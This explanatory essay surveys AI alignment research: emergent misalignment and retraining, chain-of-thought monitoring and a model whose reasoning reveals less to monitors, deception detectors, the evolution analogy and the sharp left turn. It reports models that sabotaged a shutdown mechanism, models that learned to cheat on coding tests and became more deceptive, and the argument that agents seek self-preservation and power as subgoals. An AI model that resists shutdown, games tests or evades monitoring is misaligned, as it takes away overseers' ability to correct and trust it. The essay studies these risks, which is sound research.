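Retraining can also reverse the misalignment faster than people usually reform, more like an actor dropping a role. Wang and colleagues removed almost all the misaligned answers by training the model on about 120 examples of secure code. Training on correct health advice worked nearly as well, although that model remained more likely to write insecure code.

Part of the effect may have little to do with characters. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, trained an open model on harmless but odd material. The model gave misaligned answers in 5.9 percent of its coherent responses after training on unpopular tastes in art and other aesthetic matters, and in 4.5 percent after training on crude toilet themes. Any unusual training may therefore weaken a model's earlier safety training a little. These rates are well below the 23 to 27 percent that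 Vetter and colleagues found after harmful training in a model of the same family and size. The comparison is rough, though, because the rate depends on how answers are scored. When Gupta and colleagues rescored a fixed set of answers with different graders and cutoffs, the misalignment rate ranged from 3.7 to 12.9 percent.

A model taught values by example may learn both the content of the examples and what sort of speaker would give them. This can help, as it did in the experiments with constitutions. But a developer who checks each example only for its direct effect can miss the larger effect of what it implies about the speaker.

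### Reading a model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers read this text, or have another model read it, to look for signs of misbehavior, such as a plan to cheat on a test. The method works if the model needs the written steps to reach its answer, as most people need paper to multiply two long numbers. It fails if the text misdescribes the process, as when Claude added two numbers by one method and described another. It also fails if the model can do the relevant reasoning without writing it down.

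A model's reasoning is in readable language because the model first learned from human text. Reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers does nothing to keep it readable. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, co-wrote a 2025 paper that called readable reasoning a valuable but "fragile" safeguard.

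OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published when GPT-6 Astra came out in September, reports that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include anything incriminating. OpenAI also reports that Astra behaves better on its alignment tests. These findings can both be true, but they aren't fully independent, because a monitor that relies on the written reasoning will raise fewer alarms whether the model behaves better or reveals less. OpenAI notes that its evidence comes largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and concludes that researchers need other ways to check a model.

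The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes Pachocki's warning about "unchecked alien intelligence". Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes outside experts' alarm at looped Transformers, a design that sends information through the same layers repeatedly before the model produces a word. More of the work can then happen without any text to read. Most of the experts were less concerned about Astra itself than about other companies taking the technique further, until people can't follow a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wants the industry to agree on a standard for keeping reasoning readable.

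### Judging character from conduct

An employer who sees a new cashier hand back an overpayment will trust her a little more with the keys to the shop. The inference works because people's motives are fairly stable and faking honesty for months is tiring. A model's conduct is harder to interpret. Gupta and colleagues note that the same output could come from a model following an unclear instruction, playing a role, repeating a habit that training rewarded, or pursuing a goal of its own.

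In one study, models sabotaged a mechanism for shutting them down, even when the prompt told them to allow it. In a person, this would look like a wish to survive. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda then found that much of the behaviour came from ambiguous instructions and the incentive to finish the task. A machine that blocks its off switch to finish a task is still dangerous, but the remedy depends on the cause. Clearer instructions may be enough for a confused model, but not for one that protects itself whatever anyone says.

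Researchers have built detectors that use a model's activations to tell whether it is being deceptive. Gupta and colleagues point out that these detectors may respond to things that often accompany deception, such as villainous characters or talk of high stakes, even when the answer is honest. They also examined DeceptionBench, a widely used type of test in which a model has to say something true or false in a given scenario, and found that 18 percent of the scenarios lacked the information needed to establish the truth.

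Developers also can't rely on a model's description of itself. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) reports that models' self-ratings on moral scales changed after harmful training and again after corrective training, so the ratings reflect something about the training. But the average rating moved in opposite directions for models trained on trivia and models trained on code, which makes it a poor gauge of whether a model has become misaligned.

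### The lesson of contraception

A well-known argument for expecting trained systems to go wrong comes from human evolution. Natural selection gave people a liking for sex, affection and sweet food because these likings led to more surviving children in the conditions of the time. Once people had contraception, many chose to have few children or none. By analogy, a developer who rewards a model for helping people may get a system that pursues something that merely accompanied the reward in training, such as approval. The difference might not show until the system has new options, as people did with contraception.

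Some writers expect machines to go through a "sharp left turn", in which their abilities leap ahead and the earlier safety training stops working. They compare this to humans, whose abilities shot up in a few thousand years, long after evolution had shaped their desires.

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, replies that evolution is a poor model of AI training. If a brain makes two adjustments a second, it makes about 1.2 billion in 20 years, while evolution changes the genes only once a generation. In most animals, nearly everything an individual learns dies with it, but human culture let people pass some of it on. Pope calculates that even if only one part in ten thousand survived, culture would advance about 100,000 times faster than genes. On his account, this explains the sudden leap in human abilities. AI developers have no similar store of lost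 learning to recover, because their training programs adjust the network's weights directly at every step.

Pope also disputes what contraception shows. A woman who takes the pill grew up in the modern world and formed her desires there, from her own experiences and innate rewards, so she isn't like an ancient forager moved to a modern city. Evolution couldn't detect and correct her desires as they formed, whereas developers can test a model during training and change its rewards. Pope therefore thinks that learning within a lifetime is a much better guide to how models will behave.

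In *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Pope dismisses evolution as evidence too quickly. He argues that if understanding why something happened made it irrelevant to every case with a different mechanism, people would have to give up most arguments from past examples. Pope answers with an imaginary car maker that uses landmines as hubcaps. Its cars explode, but other manufacturers can learn nothing from this about the risks of their own cars.

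Training has also become somewhat more like evolution since Pope wrote. In reinforcement learning, a model may now reason at length about a problem and then lose everything it worked out, apart from a slight change to its weights. This weakens the claim that AI training contains nothing like an inner process that starts afresh each time, but it doesn't restore the argument for a sudden leap, because the model loses far less than a lifetime of learning.

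Pope's reply works better against the leap than against the simpler claim that rewarding one thing can produce a desire for another, because that also happens in learning within a lifetime. A boy whose father praises him for a tidy room may learn to push his toys under the bed. Wang and colleagues found that models that learned to cheat on coding problems also became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight. Evolution shows that selecting for one thing can produce a mind that wants something else, but we can't infer from it how often this will happen in a process with different rewards and far more frequent correction.

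### Giving a machine the instincts of a child

If learning within a lifetime is the better comparison, one might hope to give a machine good values by bringing it up well. The researcher Steven Byrnes considers this idea in *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety 12. Two paths forward*, where he is concerned with a possible AGI that learns much as the brain does, not with today's language models. He divides the brain into a part that learns and a part that steers it. The steering part, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains innate drives that make pain bad and food good when one is hungry. In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, he argues that all human desires, including desires for compassion and justice, ultimately come from such drives.

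Byrnes therefore thinks that raising a machine in a loving home wouldn't be enough to make it care about people. Some wolves and chimpanzees brought up with great kindness have severely injured the people who raised them. A child responds to affection partly because she inherits the capacity to do so. Byrnes proposes finding out how the circuits behind human social instincts work and installing them in a machine, perhaps without the ones behind spite and lust for power. With suitable experience, the machine might then come to care about people the way people care about one another.

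He sees serious difficulties. The fact that most people are decent doesn't show that the machine would be, because it would differ from people in many ways. It would have no human childhood, probably an incomplete set of instincts, and perhaps ten times as many simulated neurons as a brain has real ones. To predict what it would value, researchers would need a theory of how instincts and experience together produce moral views, and they don't have one. Competition might also favour machines with more selfish instincts.

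A machine that keeps learning would also outgrow its upbringing. Parents can shape a child's behaviour at home, but an adult who has lived for years in a distant city may find that other habits and beliefs suit him better. Byrnes suggests starting from the assumption that childhood hardly matters in the long run, but adds that cultures and severe neglect do have lasting effects on people. A machine's upbringing might also have lasting effects if the machine did something irreversible, or rewrote itself, while it still had its early desires.

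The deep-learning pioneer Geoffrey Hinton has a similar idea but says less about how to achieve it. At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, he called for AI with maternal instincts. Futurism's *Mommy Issues* reports him saying that the only example we have of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one is "a mother being controlled by her baby". He expects caring machines would mostly choose to keep their maternal instinct, because without it they might let us die. In December he added that evolution had done a lot to make the mother respond, according to TMTPost's *Maternal Instincts are Key to AI's Co-existence With Humans* (2025). He was still making the proposal in February 2026.

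The mother and baby show that intelligence and care can go together, but not how to build care into a machine. They are also a doubtful example of control, because a baby can get its mother to feed it but can't stop her from moving to another country. TechCentral.ie (2026) quotes Hinton as saying that we need AI mothers rather than assistants, because you can fire an assistant but "you can't fire your mother". This would be reassuring if the machine's care were perfect, but if its makers had got the maternal instinct slightly wrong, they would want to be able to remove it.

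Shah (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Grow Up*, describes a more modest programme for language models. It trains them on text suited to successive ages, gives them tests from cognitive psychology, and aims to use the results to guide training. Shah reasons that many safety problems come from differences between how models and people generalise, so a model that followed a more human path might be easier to steer. Small models trained on language for children reach many milestones but still have trouble with complex sentences.

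None of these proposals has yet produced a safer machine. Byrnes can point out that instincts and upbringing often make people kind, but he still needs to identify the circuits responsible and show that they work in a machine. Hinton offers an analogy. Shah's programme has experiments behind it, but they test language and concepts, not whether staged training makes a model more honest. In the BabyLM competition, staged text brought most models little or no benefit. To test the safety claim directly, researchers could train two models on the same material, one in stages and one in random order, and compare how they behave when they could gain by deceiving someone.

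### Why likeness might not make a machine safe

Even if one of these projects produced a machine much like a person, that might not be reassuring, since people lie, bully and start wars. Karpathy attributes strong drives for power, status and dominance to natural selection. Language models haven't competed for mates or territory, so their difference from us may be an advantage here. Anyone copying human instincts into a machine would have to leave out the dangerous ones, but Byrnes warns that some helpful and harmful instincts may be impossible to separate.

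But a machine could seek power without inheriting a drive for it. Hinton expects intelligent agents to quickly acquire two subgoals, staying alive and gaining more control, because both help with almost any other goal (Fortune, 2025). A robot determined to deliver a parcel has a reason to avoid being switched off, even if it has no fear of death. This argument applies only to systems that pursue goals over time and can plan for them, and researchers disagree about how far today's models do this. If the argument holds, making a machine less like an animal would remove the inherited drive for power but not the incentive to seek power as a means to other goals.

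Good behaviour in people also depends on both instincts and circumstances. Most people need their neighbours, can't overpower a whole town, and know they could be arrested. Countries limit the powers of even popular leaders because someone who is kind in ordinary life may not behave well without checks. A machine with an ordinary person's character but much greater abilities would be in a position that almost no person has been in.

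Strength matters even more while values are still forming. A two-year-old who bites another child does little lasting harm, and her parents have years to teach her better before she can drive or sign a contract. Language models, by contrast, gain a vast amount of knowledge in pretraining, before developers do most of the work on their conduct, and later training can increase their abilities and change their values at the same time. If something goes wrong, developers may have to correct a system that already has expert knowledge.

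Developers have advantages that parents lack. They can keep a model on isolated computers, test it thousands of times, and go back to an earlier copy if training goes badly. These advantages depend on the isolation holding. OpenAI says Astra can find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step, and that the company strengthened the isolation around such models during development. Isolation can limit a model for a while, as weakness limits a child, but developers have to improve it as the model becomes more capable.

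### Watching for trouble during training

Developers would have more time to act if they could predict bad behaviour. Kendiukhov compares examining a finished model to an autopsy and argues for watching its internal mechanisms as they form, so that developers can intervene during training. This monitoring requires saving checkpoints and knowing what to look for in them.

Wang and colleagues provide the most direct evidence for this approach. They mixed good and bad examples in different proportions. Misaligned answers appeared once a quarter of the examples were bad in their health data, and once three quarters were bad in their code data. But the toxic-persona feature was already much more active when 5 percent of the examples were bad and the usual tests still detected no misalignment. The feature also became more active in the model that had learned to cheat on coding problems. That model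 was more deceptive, but it scored zero on the main misalignment test.

This resembles a blood test that detects an illness before the patient feels unwell, but the conditions were favourable. The researchers already knew what kind of misbehaviour to expect and had chosen the feature because it was connected to that misbehaviour. They also compared models before and after brief training on a narrow subject. In a full training run, millions of features may change for harmless reasons. When Wang and colleagues ranked features only by how much they changed on the training data, without using the misalignment questions, the toxic persona and three sarcasm features were still among the top 100. Someone would have to work out which of the hundred mattered, and the researchers don't know how well that would go without tests for the misbehaviour.

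Developers could also use milestones, as doctors do with children, to decide what to watch for in a model. Doctors know from generations of children when speech usually starts and what a delay may mean, so they worry about a toddler who doesn't speak. Models trained in similar ways also tend to acquire simple skills in a similar order, so developers could build up charts of their own. One candidate is recognizing when someone holds a false belief, which OLMo 2 models began to do only late in pretraining. A system that can't represent what someone wrongly believes should have difficulty planning a deception. But those models relied partly on the word "thinks", so passing a false-belief test wouldn't show that a model could plan a deception. A model that failed could still give misleading answers that need no plan.

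Developers also need enough time between the warning and the danger. Kendiukhov describes a dispute about whether models acquire some abilities suddenly or only seem to because of all-or-nothing scoring. Some researchers have found jumps with finer measures too. He also cites research in which a model's loss during pretraining predicted its abilities better than its size did. A developer could therefore note the loss at which one model acquired a risky skill and examine the next model closely before it reaches that point. Developers have no such record for a skill that no earlier model has had.
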